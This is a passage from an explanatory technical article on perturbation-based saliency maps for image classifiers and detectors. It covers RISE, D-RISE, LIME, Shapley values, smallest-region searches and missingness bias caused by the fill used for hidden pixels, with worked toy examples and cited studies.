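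Petsiuk and colleagues show failures of this kind in their appendix. In two examples, the map picks up important features but "cannot get rid of the background noise", which they attribute partly to using only a sample of the possible masks. They say noisy maps are especially common when a picture contains objects of different sizes. Heat on the background can therefore come from the sampling of masks even when the network isn't using the background as a shortcut.

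Running the method again with new masks directly checks whether its maps are repeatable. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, made three maps for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They used 32,768 masks per map, four times as many as Petsiuk and colleagues used for the same type of network. The three maps agreed for only 389 photographs.

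The figure depends on what counts as agreement. Brunke and colleagues set the maximum distance between maps at the peak of a histogram of the distances they had measured, and confirmed by eye that this threshold gave good results. These averages always converge with enough masks, so the other 611 photographs needed more masks or a looser threshold. Some of those maps may have differed only in faint regions. The result shows that 8,000 masks do not guarantee a stable map, but it is not enough to support Brunke and colleagues' conclusion that methods like RISE "should not be used in practice".

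*Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) reports more favourable results for photographs with a single instance of the object. Its consistency score for RISE rose from 0.957 with 100 masks to 0.996 with 1,000 and 0.999 with 4,000. Petsiuk and colleagues also found that their test results barely changed across three runs, but those results are averages over collections of photographs, and such averages can be steady even when individual maps vary.

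One of the unstable cases was a photograph of several goldfish. Brunke and colleagues suggest that hiding half the picture nearly always left at least one fish visible, so almost every mask got a high score. When they lowered the chance of each part of the picture being visible from 0.5 to 0.1, the three maps agreed, but only as the number of masks approached 32,768.

The arithmetic supports their explanation. Suppose any one of $k$ fish is enough for the full score. A given fish then matters only when all the others are hidden, so the difference between the average scores with it visible and with it hidden is $(1 - p)^{k-1}$ of the full effect. With five fish, that is 6% at $p = 0.5$ and 66% at $p = 0.1$. In the toy classifier, the head's difference is $0.6(1 - p)$, which is 0.54 at $p = 0.1$, 0.3 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.06 at $p = 0.9$, while the grass stays at 0.3. Whether the map ranks the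 head above the grass therefore depends on $p$, which is not a property of the network.

Finer grids need more masks because each cell has a smaller effect on the score. Koprolin and colleagues used an 18 by 36 grid on a weather model and compared maps made from independent sets of masks. The average correlation between maps was 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024. If the noise variance falls in proportion to $1/N$, a correlation of 0.68 at 1,024 masks implies one of 0.06 at 32, as measured, and reaching 0.95 would take about 9,000 masks.

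Fixing the random seed, which xaitk-saliency allows, makes a map reproducible but no more accurate, since the same accidental blobs appear each time. Even maps made from different masks can look alike and still be misleading, because any error caused by the fill occurs in all of them.

### A black sheep and a bird

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced RISE with two photographs that a ResNet-50 network had partly misclassified. The first shows several sheep, but the network also predicted "cow". The map for "sheep" marks the white sheep, while the map for "cow" marks a black one. The second shows two birds, and the network gave "bird" a probability of 100% and "person" 39%. These add up to more than 100%, so the network evidently scores each class separately. The map for "person" falls mostly on the bird on the left.

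Heatmaps are useful for studying errors, because a map for a wrong label can't look right just by highlighting the correct object. The sheep photograph contains no cow, so nobody could have pointed to one before seeing the map. The sheep and cow maps also come from the same masks, so the difference between their hot spots is unlikely to be due to which pixels the masks happened to show.

The maps show where the evidence for "cow" is but not what it consists of. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep. That is plausible, but the animal's pose or size could also be responsible. Recolouring the animal in the photograph would be a better test. Hatakeyama and colleagues extended RISE to examine colour by covering patches with several colours and making one map for each. For a stop sign, their maps showed that red in the outer part of the sign counted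 strongly towards the class and that the other colours did not.

### Extending the method to object detectors

An object detector draws a labelled box around each object, so there is no single score to average. It also produces many overlapping candidate boxes, which change whenever a mask hides part of the picture. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2021) solved this with D-RISE, which measures how well the detector can still reproduce a chosen detection.

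For each masked picture, D-RISE compares the chosen detection with every candidate box. It multiplies three numbers:

- the overlap of the two boxes, as a share of the area they cover together
- the similarity of their class probabilities, measured as the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers
- the detector's confidence that the candidate box contains any object at all, if the detector reports one

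The mask's weight is the highest product among the candidates, and the rest works as in RISE. A candidate must score well on every factor to get a high product, so a box in the right place with the wrong label gets a low one, as does a box with the right label in the wrong place.

A map can also be made for a box and label that the detector didn't output. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues made one for a backpack that a detector had missed, using the correct box and label, and it highlighted the straps. The detector had apparently responded to the straps but still failed to detect the backpack. In another photograph, a detector labelled a television as a microwave. Based on the map, they attribute the error to the television's surroundings.

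D-RISE maps also showed heat outside the boxes, on the ski poles for skis and on the tap for a sink. The heat in a single map could be a sampling accident, particularly since the standard setting uses only 5,000 masks for a 16 by 16 grid. Maps made with a 30 by 30 grid had more speckles, which Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues attributed to too few masks. But they also cropped, aligned and averaged the maps of all detected sinks, and the heat above the basin remained. Random errors would mostly cancel out, because they fall in different places in different photographs. The detector had learned to use the tap because it appears above the basin in most pictures, even though the training labels left it out of the sink's box. Since each mask's weight combines position and label, the map alone doesn't show whether the tap helps the detector recognise the sink or only place the box.

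The 5,000 runs took about 70 seconds per picture for the YOLOv3 detector and 170 seconds for the Faster R-CNN detector on a graphics processor of the time. One set of runs covers all the detections in a picture.

### Getting by with fewer runs

Much recent work still uses thousands of masks. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) says that RISE typically needs thousands of masks to converge and advises researchers to report the number of masks and the cell size. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid as a neutral comparison for methods that depend on a network's internal design.

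Choosing the masks and the formula carefully can make the estimate converge in fewer runs. *Look at the Variance!* (2021) does this with Sobol indices, which divide the variation in the score among the patches. With 492 runs, the method did about as well in a deletion test as RISE with 8,000. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents the same method and reports that its maps vary less than RISE's at a given number of runs. Both papers measure convergence by comparing each method's maps with its own map after 10,000 runs, so a method that converged quickly to an inaccurate map would still score well.

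Newer methods save runs by using earlier results to decide what to hide next, whereas RISE draws every mask at random. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a greedy search over 50 irregular regions of the picture. At each step, the greedy search tries every remaining region and keeps the one that best supports the class when shown and most weakens it when removed, so the number of runs grows with the square of the number of regions. PhaseWin reduces the number of runs by scanning all the remaining regions only occasionally. After each scan, it keeps the best region, sets the weak ones aside and rechecks only a shortlist.

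On photographs that three classifiers had labelled correctly, PhaseWin needed 872 to 951 runs on average, compared with about 1,740 for the greedy search and 5,000 for RISE. It also did better than RISE in deletion and insertion tests, partly because its search maximises nearly the same quantity that those tests measure. PhaseWin ranks regions by the order in which it selected them and, unlike RISE, doesn't estimate an average effect for each.

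*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, a method that improves its random masks over several rounds. In each round, TRACE draws masks that each show a fixed number of regions, selects the highest-scoring masks and makes their regions more likely to appear in the next round. It then returns the best mask it has tried. TRACE can also provide a starting point for another search. On two of the classifiers, with 64 regions, a greedy search took about 4,100 runs alone and 3,600 to 3,700 with TRACE, including TRACE's own runs. PhaseWin with TRACE took 1,500 to 1,900, roughly as many as PhaseWin alone.

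The result still varies somewhat from run to run, and the user must choose the number of regions in advance. By default, TRACE also searches only for regions that are enough to support the class, so it can leave out redundant evidence. In the toy classifier, the best pair of patches is the grass with either the head or the tail. TRACE would return one of those pairs and omit the other part of the animal, while a RISE map with enough masks marks all three patches.

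## Other ways to turn masked images into a map

An occlusion map and a RISE map can assign different values to the toy cow even when they use the same fill and the same classifier score, because they summarise the scores differently. The toy picture has 16 combinations of visible patches, and each way of summarising their scores in a map measures something different.

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee describe 26 explanation methods by three choices:

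- how the method removes part of the input, for example by painting it black or blurring it
- which output the method watches
- how the method summarises the results

Most image methods measure changes in the score of one class. Others measure changes in the loss, which is how far the output is from the correct label, so their maps mark the parts of the image that improve or worsen the prediction. The choices are independent, and Covert, Lundberg and Lee built more than 60 new methods by combining them. Occlusion maps, RISE and the image version of LIME differ mainly in how they summarize the results.

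### Fitting a linear formula

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) summarises the scores with a formula that predicts the score from which regions are visible. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any kind of classifier. For a photograph, the steps are:

1. Divide the photograph into superpixels, which are connected regions of similar pixels.
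2. Make many copies of the photograph, each with a random set of superpixels greyed out.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the score for the class of interest.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original photograph.
5. Fit the formula to the weighted scores and colour each superpixel by its coefficient.

The formula is $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is 1 if superpixel $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The fit chooses the coefficients $\phi_i$ that minimise

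$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(v(z) - g(z)\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $v(z)$ is the classifier's score for the copy, $D(z)$ is the distance between the copy and the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance.

Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the number of superpixels in the formula, to 10 in their image example. They choose these with Lasso, a fitting method that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the formula with only the chosen superpixels. A blank superpixel on a LIME map may therefore still have a small effect. Explaining one prediction of the Inception network took them about 10 minutes. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* gives the LIME software's default settings as 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies.

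The outlines on a LIME map come from the segmentation, not from the network. If the map follows a dog's back neatly, it does so because a superpixel boundary already ran along it before the classifier saw any masked copy. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) describes segmentation as crucial to the explanation and says LIME uses the Quick-Shift algorithm for it by default.

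In the toy example, a fit that gives all 16 pictures equal weight has coefficients of 0.3 each for the head, tail and grass, and 0 for the sky, the same as the differences between mean scores in the RISE example. They match because an equally weighted fit gives each patch its Banzhaf value, as *Explaining by Removing* points out. The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, is the average change in the score when a patch becomes visible, over all combinations of the other patches.

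LIME's nearness weights change the result. If a copy's weight halves with every hidden patch, the head and the tail get 0.2 each, while the grass stays at 0.3. This is because the head matters only when the tail is hidden, and copies with the tail hidden now have less weight. If the weights fall more steeply, the values for the head and tail approach 0, as on the occlusion map. The ranking of animal and grass therefore depends on $\sigma$, which the user chooses.

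Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the approach. Hiding superpixels can't explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the tone covers the whole picture. If the score depends strongly on combinations of regions, no linear formula will fit well, even near the original picture. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing that number with the map.

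### Sharing out the score

Shapley values divide the difference in score between the full picture and the fully covered picture among the patches. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) used them as the basis for a family of explanation methods called SHAP.

To compute them, start with every patch covered and uncover the patches one at a time in some order. Credit each patch with the change in the score when it appears, then average its credits over all possible orders. In the notation used earlier for occlusion maps, with $d$ as the number of patches, the result is

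$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

In the toy example, whichever of the head and tail appears first gets the whole 0.6, and the other gets nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each averages 0.3. The grass gets 0.3 and the sky 0, as in the equally weighted fit.

The equally weighted fit and the Shapley calculation no longer agree when a third part can substitute for the other two. For example, the toy picture could have another patch with the cow's ear, and the classifier could add its 0.6 if the head, the tail or the ear is visible. In the equally weighted fit, each part matters only when the other two are hidden, which is the case in a quarter of the combinations, so each gets 0.15. In the Shapley calculation, each part comes before the other two in a third of the orders, so each gets 0.20. Only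 the Shapley values add up to the animal's 0.6.

*Explaining by Removing* shows that four different summaries are all linear fits to the same scores, with different weights. For the toy picture with the ear, they give:

| Pictures that count in the fit | What a patch's value measures | Each animal part | Grass | Sum over all patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full picture and those with one patch hidden | the drop when only this patch is hidden (occlusion map) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
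| The covered picture and those with one patch visible | the rise when only this patch is shown | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| All pictures equally | the average change over all combinations (Banzhaf) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| All pictures, with Shapley weights | the average change over all orders (Shapley) | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The full picture scores 0.9 more than the covered one, and only the Shapley values add up to that difference, a property called completeness. They also don't depend on $p$, the chance that RISE leaves a patch visible. A patch's Shapley value is exactly the difference between the mean score when the patch is visible and the mean score when it is hidden, averaged evenly over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1. In the photograph of five interchangeable goldfish, each fish would get a fifth of the effect, compared with 6% at $p = 0.5$.

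Since a photograph has far too many combinations to try them all, Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP method estimates the values from a sample of masks, using the same linear formula as LIME but with the weights

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

These weights are largest for pictures that are almost fully visible or almost fully covered. With 50 superpixels, the 50 masks that show a single superpixel have about 13 times as much total weight as the 126 trillion masks that show 25. The weight is infinite for the fully visible and fully covered pictures, so in practice the fit must match those two scores exactly, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains. The estimated values therefore add up correctly even when a small sample makes individual values wrong, so a correct total is not evidence that the map is accurate.

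Lundberg and Lee chose these weights because no others make the fit return Shapley values. They criticise LIME's weights as guesswork that can break completeness or a property they call consistency. Consistency means that a patch's value must not fall when the classifier changes so that the patch contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is visible. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that the Shapley weights and LIME's weights divide non-linear effects among the inputs quite differently.

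Covert, Lundberg and Lee consider Shapley values the most complete of these summaries, but they accept that the best choice may depend on the use. Photographs give a reason for caution, because image patches are not natural units like the players in a game. If the segmentation puts the head and the ear into one superpixel instead of two, the total Shapley value of that area falls from 0.4 to 0.3, although neither the classifier nor the photograph has changed. The area's total Banzhaf value is 0.3 either way, because merging two patches preserves the sum of their Banzhaf values. However, the merge raises the tail's value under both summaries.

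### Searching for the smallest region

A method can also look for the smallest region that determines the classifier's answer, rather than giving every patch a number. In the original toy example, without the ear, the head alone keeps the score at 0.7, and so does the tail alone. The smallest region that is enough for 0.7 is therefore a single patch, and either of the two works equally well. To push the score below 0.5, the method must remove both the head and the tail.

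Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, turned both searches into optimisation problems. Their mask $m$ is 1 where the photograph stays sharp and 0 where it is fully blurred. In the "deletion game", the search looks for a small area whose removal lowers the class score $f$, and in the "preservation game" for a small area that keeps it high:

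$$\text{deletion: } \min_m\ \lambda \sum_u \big(1 - m(u)\big) + f(x; m) \qquad \text{preservation: } \min_m\ \lambda \sum_u m(u) - f(x; m)$$

The sums run over the pixels $u$ of the photograph $x$, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each pixel that the mask deletes or keeps. The mask starts as a blurred disc in the middle of the photograph, and the search improves it in 300 steps using the gradient of the score. Unlike LIME or KernelSHAP, the search therefore needs access to the network's gradients.

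Oddities of the network affect this kind of search more than they affect an average over random masks, because the search looks for whatever changes the score most. Early versions drew swirls along the rim of a cup, and in another photograph added sharp shapes to the sky instead of deleting the pole the network was meant to recognise. Fong and Vedaldi reduced the problem by using a coarse 28 by 28 mask, penalising rough outlines and shifting the photograph slightly at random during the search.

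The resulting masks are easy to test. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that the training photographs for this class contain more spoons than jars, which seemed true of those they looked at. For a truck, another heatmap method had highlighted the rear bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the truck's probability from 0.717 to 0.850.

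In their *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation”*, Fong and Vedaldi prefer the deletion game because its maps look better to them and there is always some evidence to delete. If the network barely recognises the object, a preservation mask can hardly raise the score without exploiting a quirk. Although the two games test different things, this is a practical reason to prefer deletion.

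The penalty $\lambda$ causes another problem. In the toy example, the best deletion mask removes the head, the tail and the grass if the penalty is 0.29 per deleted patch, but removes nothing if it is 0.31. No penalty makes removing only the head and tail the single best answer. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, criticised the earlier method because score, area and smoothness have no common unit, so the meaning of the trade-off is unclear.

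They solve this by fixing the area in advance. For each of several areas, from 5% to 80% of the picture, they search for the mask that keeps the score highest. They then report the smallest area at which the score reaches a target, usually the score of the whole photograph. For a photograph of a porcupine, about 15% of the picture scored higher than the whole picture, and blurring about 20% had much the same effect as blurring all of it.

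Fong and colleagues also report that in 98.45% of ImageNet validation photographs, the score never fell as the area grew towards the optimal size. This is weaker evidence for steady accumulation than it seems, because it compares only the best mask of each size. It doesn't show that adding any particular region raises the score, and the ladybird example shows that adding pixels can lower it. There is also nothing to compare when a photograph reaches its target at one of the two smallest areas.

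In *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020) studied how abruptly a shrinking patch stops being enough to classify a picture. They used pictures 32 pixels wide and trained a separate network for each of 16 patch sizes to classify a picture from its most informative square patch. For 3,492 of 5,000 test pictures, confidence in the correct class fell by more than 0.5 between one patch size and the next, which was only two pixels narrower. Some of that drop may come from switching networks. They also found that a picture can contain several patches that are each enough to classify it but stop being enough if made smaller.

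*Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (Valois, Niinuma and Fukui, 2023) uses the idea of a smallest sufficient set to grade ordinary heatmaps. It counts how many of a map's top pixels are needed to bring the network's internal features close to their original values. Maps that need fewer pixels get better grades.

SEAMS (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026, *What Pixels Are Enough?*) is a recent version of the preservation game. It looks for a small mask that keeps an output close to its original value instead of making it as high as possible. The output can be a class probability or the list of numbers the network uses to represent the whole picture. The fill mixes a blurred copy of the photograph with a heavily distorted one, so colours and textures that would survive blurring can't preserve the output.

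In one test, Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest from their surroundings. On a vision transformer, the correct class then had an average probability of 74.2% with SEAMS, 56.4% with the best competing method and 23.7% with extremal perturbations. SEAMS has an advantage here because it searches for nearly what the test measures, although the test uses a different fill. A longer search can lower the probability, because it produces smaller masks and leaves more of the top 10% unranked. The average was 79.6% with 50 steps, which took about 5 seconds per picture, and 73.1% with 500 steps, which took 49 seconds.

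Masks from different random seeds correlated at 0.83 to 0.87 for the same network, but masks from a vision transformer and a convolutional network correlated at only 0.27 to 0.33. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the two networks rely on different evidence. But if either the head or the tail were enough for both networks, one search could settle on the head and the other on the tail, producing masks with no overlap. Agreement between seeds doesn't rule this out, since every search starts from the same uniform mask and may reach the same sufficient region each time, even if there are others. Trędowicz and colleagues do caution that a mask is sufficient only in combination with their fill.

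### What one number per region leaves out

A Shapley map can't distinguish parts that replace each other from parts that work only together. Compare the original toy classifier, which adds 0.6 if the head or the tail is visible, with the version that adds it only if both are:

| | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion map (head, tail, grass) | 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 |
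| Shapley values (head, tail, grass) | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Smallest region that keeps the score at 0.7 | the head, or the tail | the head and the tail |
| Smallest removal that gets the score below 0.5 | the head and the tail | the head, or the tail |

The Shapley values are identical because each patch's value includes half of any effect it shares with one other patch. In the first classifier, the head and the tail each add 0.6 when shown alone, but showing both adds 0.6 less than the sum of the two, so each part gets 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. In the second, neither part adds anything alone and showing both adds 0.6, so each part gets half of that, which is also 0.3.

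The error of the linear fit does show whether either part is enough or both are needed. For the full picture, whose true score is 1.0, the equally weighted formula predicts 1.15 if either part is enough and 0.85 if both are needed. A prediction that is too high therefore suggests redundant parts, and one that is too low suggests parts that work together. This makes it useful to report the quality of the fit, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggest, although the two effects can cancel out here too.

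In their paper on TRACE, Gu and colleagues criticise methods that score regions one at a time, because these can miss evidence that is useful only in combination. They add that the best set of a given size need not consist of the first regions in a greedy ranking. In the second toy classifier, for example, the grass scores 0.4 when shown alone and every other patch scores 0.1, so a greedy search starts with the grass. Adding any second patch to the grass leaves the score at 0.4, but the best pair, the head and the tail, scores 0.7.

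TRACE avoids this by scoring whole sets. Gu and colleagues also propose CoPair, which merges neighbouring regions into larger groups and tests the most promising groups in pairs before a finer search. This can find a head and a tail that lie far apart. But a large group may contain background that contributes nothing, so CoPair's groups are meant only to start the search, not as a final map.

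## What replaces the hidden pixels

An ordinary image classifier needs a number at every position of its input, and no number can mark a pixel as missing. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out that a convolutional network cannot skip hidden pixels, because its filters slide over one unbroken grid. Each value on a heatmap made by hiding pixels therefore compares the original photograph with a particular altered version, and filling the hidden pixels differently can change the value.

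Setting the hidden pixels to zero can make them black or grey, depending on when it is done. Many programs subtract the average colour of the training photographs from a picture before passing it to the network. Zero means black before this subtraction and grey after it. RISE's formula, which multiplies the image by a mask, can be applied either before or after the subtraction.

Suppose the hidden region is a cow's head. The common fills differ in what they leave of it and what they put there:

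| Fill | What survives of the region | What the fill adds | What the score change measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey or another mean colour | its outline, if the mask follows the object | a flat area with sharp edges | the effect of painting the region that colour |
| Black | its outline, and any parts that were already black | a dark shape | the effect of painting the region black |
| Blur | colours and rough shapes | an out-of-focus area | the effect of losing fine detail |
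| Random pixels | its outline | a speckled texture | the effect of turning the region into noise |
| Piece of another image | its outline | whatever the other image shows | the effect of exchanging one content for another |
| Generated background | whatever a generator can infer from the surroundings | plausible content, sometimes a new object | the effect of putting something likely there |
| Dropped or masked patches (vision transformers only) | the positions of the gaps | no pixels, but an incomplete set of patches | the effect of withholding the patches |

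### What the simple fills leave behind

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* measures how much evidence of a bird remains after its pixels are replaced. It takes 1,000 photographs of birds, cuts out each bird along its outline and fills the hole in four ways. A standard classifier named the right class for 92.3% of the intact photographs, 26.4% of those filled with blur, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with a generated background and 4.4% with random noise.

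Lower accuracy here doesn't mean that a fill removed the bird more cleanly. Noise gave the lowest accuracy even though the bird's silhouette stayed visible, so the speckle itself may have caused some of the loss. The network may also have used the scenery to get some of the remaining answers right, and a heatmap ought to show that.

Blur leaves more of the original information in place than the other replacements do. When the same study blurred entire photographs, the average probability of the correct class was still 0.32. Petsiuk and colleagues found that blur hides small regions poorly, because a good classifier can fill in the missing detail from the surroundings and the traces that remain. A map made with blur can therefore miss evidence in colour or rough shape, which blur preserves.

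A flat colour may fail to hide an object of a similar colour. By default, LIME paints each superpixel in its own average colour, which hardly changes a plain object. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight rules for choosing the colour, including black, on a photograph of a sticking plaster, and none of the maps ranked the plaster first. They explain that such failures may occur because the colour is too similar or because the shape of the painted area still reveals the object. Part of their evidence that the plaster should rank first is the network's gradient, which suggests this but doesn't prove it.

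Random pixels can match the photograph's colours better than a flat fill does. According to *IBO* (2024), a study of fills for microscope images of tissue, drawing each hidden pixel from the picture's own range of intensities is more realistic than black or blur, though it can still add artefacts. The pixels are still arranged at random, so they leave speckle, as do Zhou and colleagues' random patches, described earlier.

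A piece of another photograph has natural texture, but its content can also affect the score. If a piece of a sheep covers the cow's head, the "cow" score may fall because the head is gone or because wool has appeared. Averaging over pieces from many photographs would reduce the second effect, but the seams around each piece would remain.

### Balloons and jigsaw puzzles

The border of a fill can look like an object. Petsiuk and colleagues note that if an oval part of a photograph is revealed on a plain canvas, the classifier may label the picture "balloon" with high probability. The evidence for "balloon" is the edge between photograph and canvas, which exists only because of the mask. A blurred canvas reduces the problem because it creates no sharp edges, so Petsiuk and colleagues used blur when restoring pixels and a constant colour when removing them.

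Such false evidence is common in LIME's samples. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* collected 100,000 of them, made by greying out random superpixels in 200 photographs. The classifier labelled about 20.5% of them "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom with grey-brown folds. An even spread across all 1,000 labels would give these three a combined 0.3%. The spread was almost even when the hidden superpixels were replaced with generated fills.

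The outline of a mask can also indicate the correct class, since a bird-shaped hole suggests a bird. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) therefore recommends fills that make the mask hard to locate in the filled image.

### The out-of-distribution objection

Greyed-out photographs are out-of-distribution images, unlike anything in the training data. Critics of these heatmaps build an argument on this:

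1. A heatmap credits a region with the drop in score that occurs when a fill covers it.
2. Training fits the network's outputs to intact photographs and leaves its outputs on photographs with holes unchecked.
3. The score can therefore drop because evidence is gone, because the fill adds evidence for another class, or because the picture as a whole has become strange.
4. The score alone doesn't reveal which of these happened.

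A drop in probability is not enough to show that the hidden region held evidence for the class. In one photograph of a freight car, the classifier gave the "freight car" class a probability of 0.832. A grey patch over part of the car reduced it to 0.391, and greying out much of the background, with the car still in view, reduced it to 0.003. Taken at face value, these drops would mean that the scenery matters far more than the car.

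If the strangeness of a patched image lowers every score by the same amount, the occlusion map is too high everywhere but still ranks the patches correctly. The ranking becomes less accurate when the effect depends on where the patch is. In the same study, a grey 53-pixel patch lowered the score of a photograph of a nail well before it reached the nail, which produced a large blob of heat around the object. Over 1,000 photographs, the average change with the patch outside the object's box was 0.09 for grey and 0.04 for a generated fill. Strangeness may not account for all of that difference, because a generator that redraws the scenery also restores any evidence in it.

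Random-mask methods have a further problem because they hide a large part of the picture in every run. In a photograph of a kuvasz, a white dog, nearly every greyed-out sample scored close to zero whatever the mask hid, and four of the five samples shown got the label "paper towel". The scores LIME used therefore barely varied, and its map changed with each random seed. With generated fills, the score stayed high unless the mask covered the dog's eye.

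Defenders of the simple fills can point out that the score did fall when the patch turned grey, and a map of those drops correctly describes how the network responds to grey patches. The objection is to using that map to infer what the network relies on in the intact photograph, which is usually what people want to know.

### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues studied the problem systematically in 2022 and gave the name missingness bias to errors caused by the fill rather than by the loss of the pixels under it. They compared a convolutional network, ResNet-50, with a vision transformer of similar size, ViT-S, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed them step by step in three orders: at random, most salient first and least salient first.

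Jain and colleagues replaced hidden patches with black for ResNet-50 but removed them for ViT-S. A vision transformer turns each patch into a list of numbers that encodes its content and position, and its attention layers accept any number of these lists. Deleting a patch's list before the first attention layer doesn't change the positions of the others, and no colour has to replace the missing patch.

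When half of each photograph was blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter blacked out, the predictions that had changed were already mostly unrelated in meaning to the original class. ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first. ViT-S's predictions stayed the same for much longer and, when they did change, tended to be related to the original class. Filling the patches with the mean colour, random colours or random pixels affected ResNet-50 much as black did. Blurring them caused less bias, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise the contents of fully blurred photographs.

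The main comparison changes both the network and the way of removing patches. A further experiment separates the two by blacking out patches for ViT-S as well. ViT-S still did much better than ResNet-50, so part of its advantage comes from the transformer itself. It did better again when the patches were dropped instead.

The bias also affected heatmaps. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps with eight different fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the maps agreed barely more than random maps would. The transformer's maps agreed perfectly because dropping a patch involves no colour, so their agreement is not evidence that the maps were right.

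A second, more informative test removed the patches ranked highest by four kinds of map: the network's own, one from a network of the same design with a different random start, one from a network of the other design, and a random one. For ResNet-50, the answer changed at about the same rate whichever map was used. For ViT-S, removing patches ranked highest by its own maps changed the answer fastest, while using random maps had little effect.

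Dropping patches also requires access to the network's internals, and it can't reproduce the half-dimmed pixels in RISE's masks or the gradual masks in Fong and Vedaldi's search, because each patch is either present or absent. When a region crosses patch borders, Jain and colleagues drop every patch it touches, which removes slightly more than intended. An incomplete set of patches also differs from the full sets used in training, although ViT-S still performed well with it.

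The fill can also change a vision transformer's answer. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, show photographs for which deleting, blurring or averaging random pixels changed the answers of both a ResNet and a vision transformer, although most of the content was still visible. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, report a more worrying case, in which a transformer correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but classified the scan as healthy when black patches covered irrelevant parts and left the tumour in view. Across scans, black patches systematically pushed its answers towards "healthy". A heatmap made with black patches could therefore mark irrelevant tissue as evidence for a tumour.

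### Getting the network used to holes

If the trouble is that the network was never trained on images with holes, training it on such images should help. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out at random. Its predictions then stayed the same for much longer as patches were removed, and its own LIME maps did better than the other three kinds. Retraining made little difference to ViT-S with dropped patches.

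Retraining ResNet-50 takes about 20 hours on four graphics processors. A more serious problem is that retraining produces a different network. The new network may have learned to rely on more of the picture because half of it was repeatedly hidden during retraining, so a map of the evidence it uses need not apply to the original network.

Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, avoid the mismatch by training the classifier with masks from the start. One network draws a mask for each picture, and a second learns to classify both the masked and intact versions. Random noise with the same mean and spread as the picture replaces the hidden pixels. They report accuracy close to that of an ordinary classifier on five tasks. This doesn't help explain a classifier already in use. The masking network also sees the whole picture,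 so it could in principle reveal the class through the shape of its mask, as a bird-shaped hole does.

Sridhar and colleagues leave the network alone and correct its outputs. If $z$ is the list of logits for a masked picture, the corrected logits are

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

The correction's parameters, $W$ and $b$, are chosen so that the corrected answer for a masked picture matches the network's answer for the intact one. For a classifier with three classes, they contain only 12 numbers. When bias is measured by how far masking shifts the frequencies of the predicted classes, the correction often matched or outperformed retraining or attention masks.

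That measure is lenient, because class frequencies can look right even when individual answers are wrong. The training target is also the same whether the mask hides the background or the tumour, so the correction is trained to output "tumour" even when the tumour is covered. This could weaken the drop that a heatmap should record.

### Generated backgrounds

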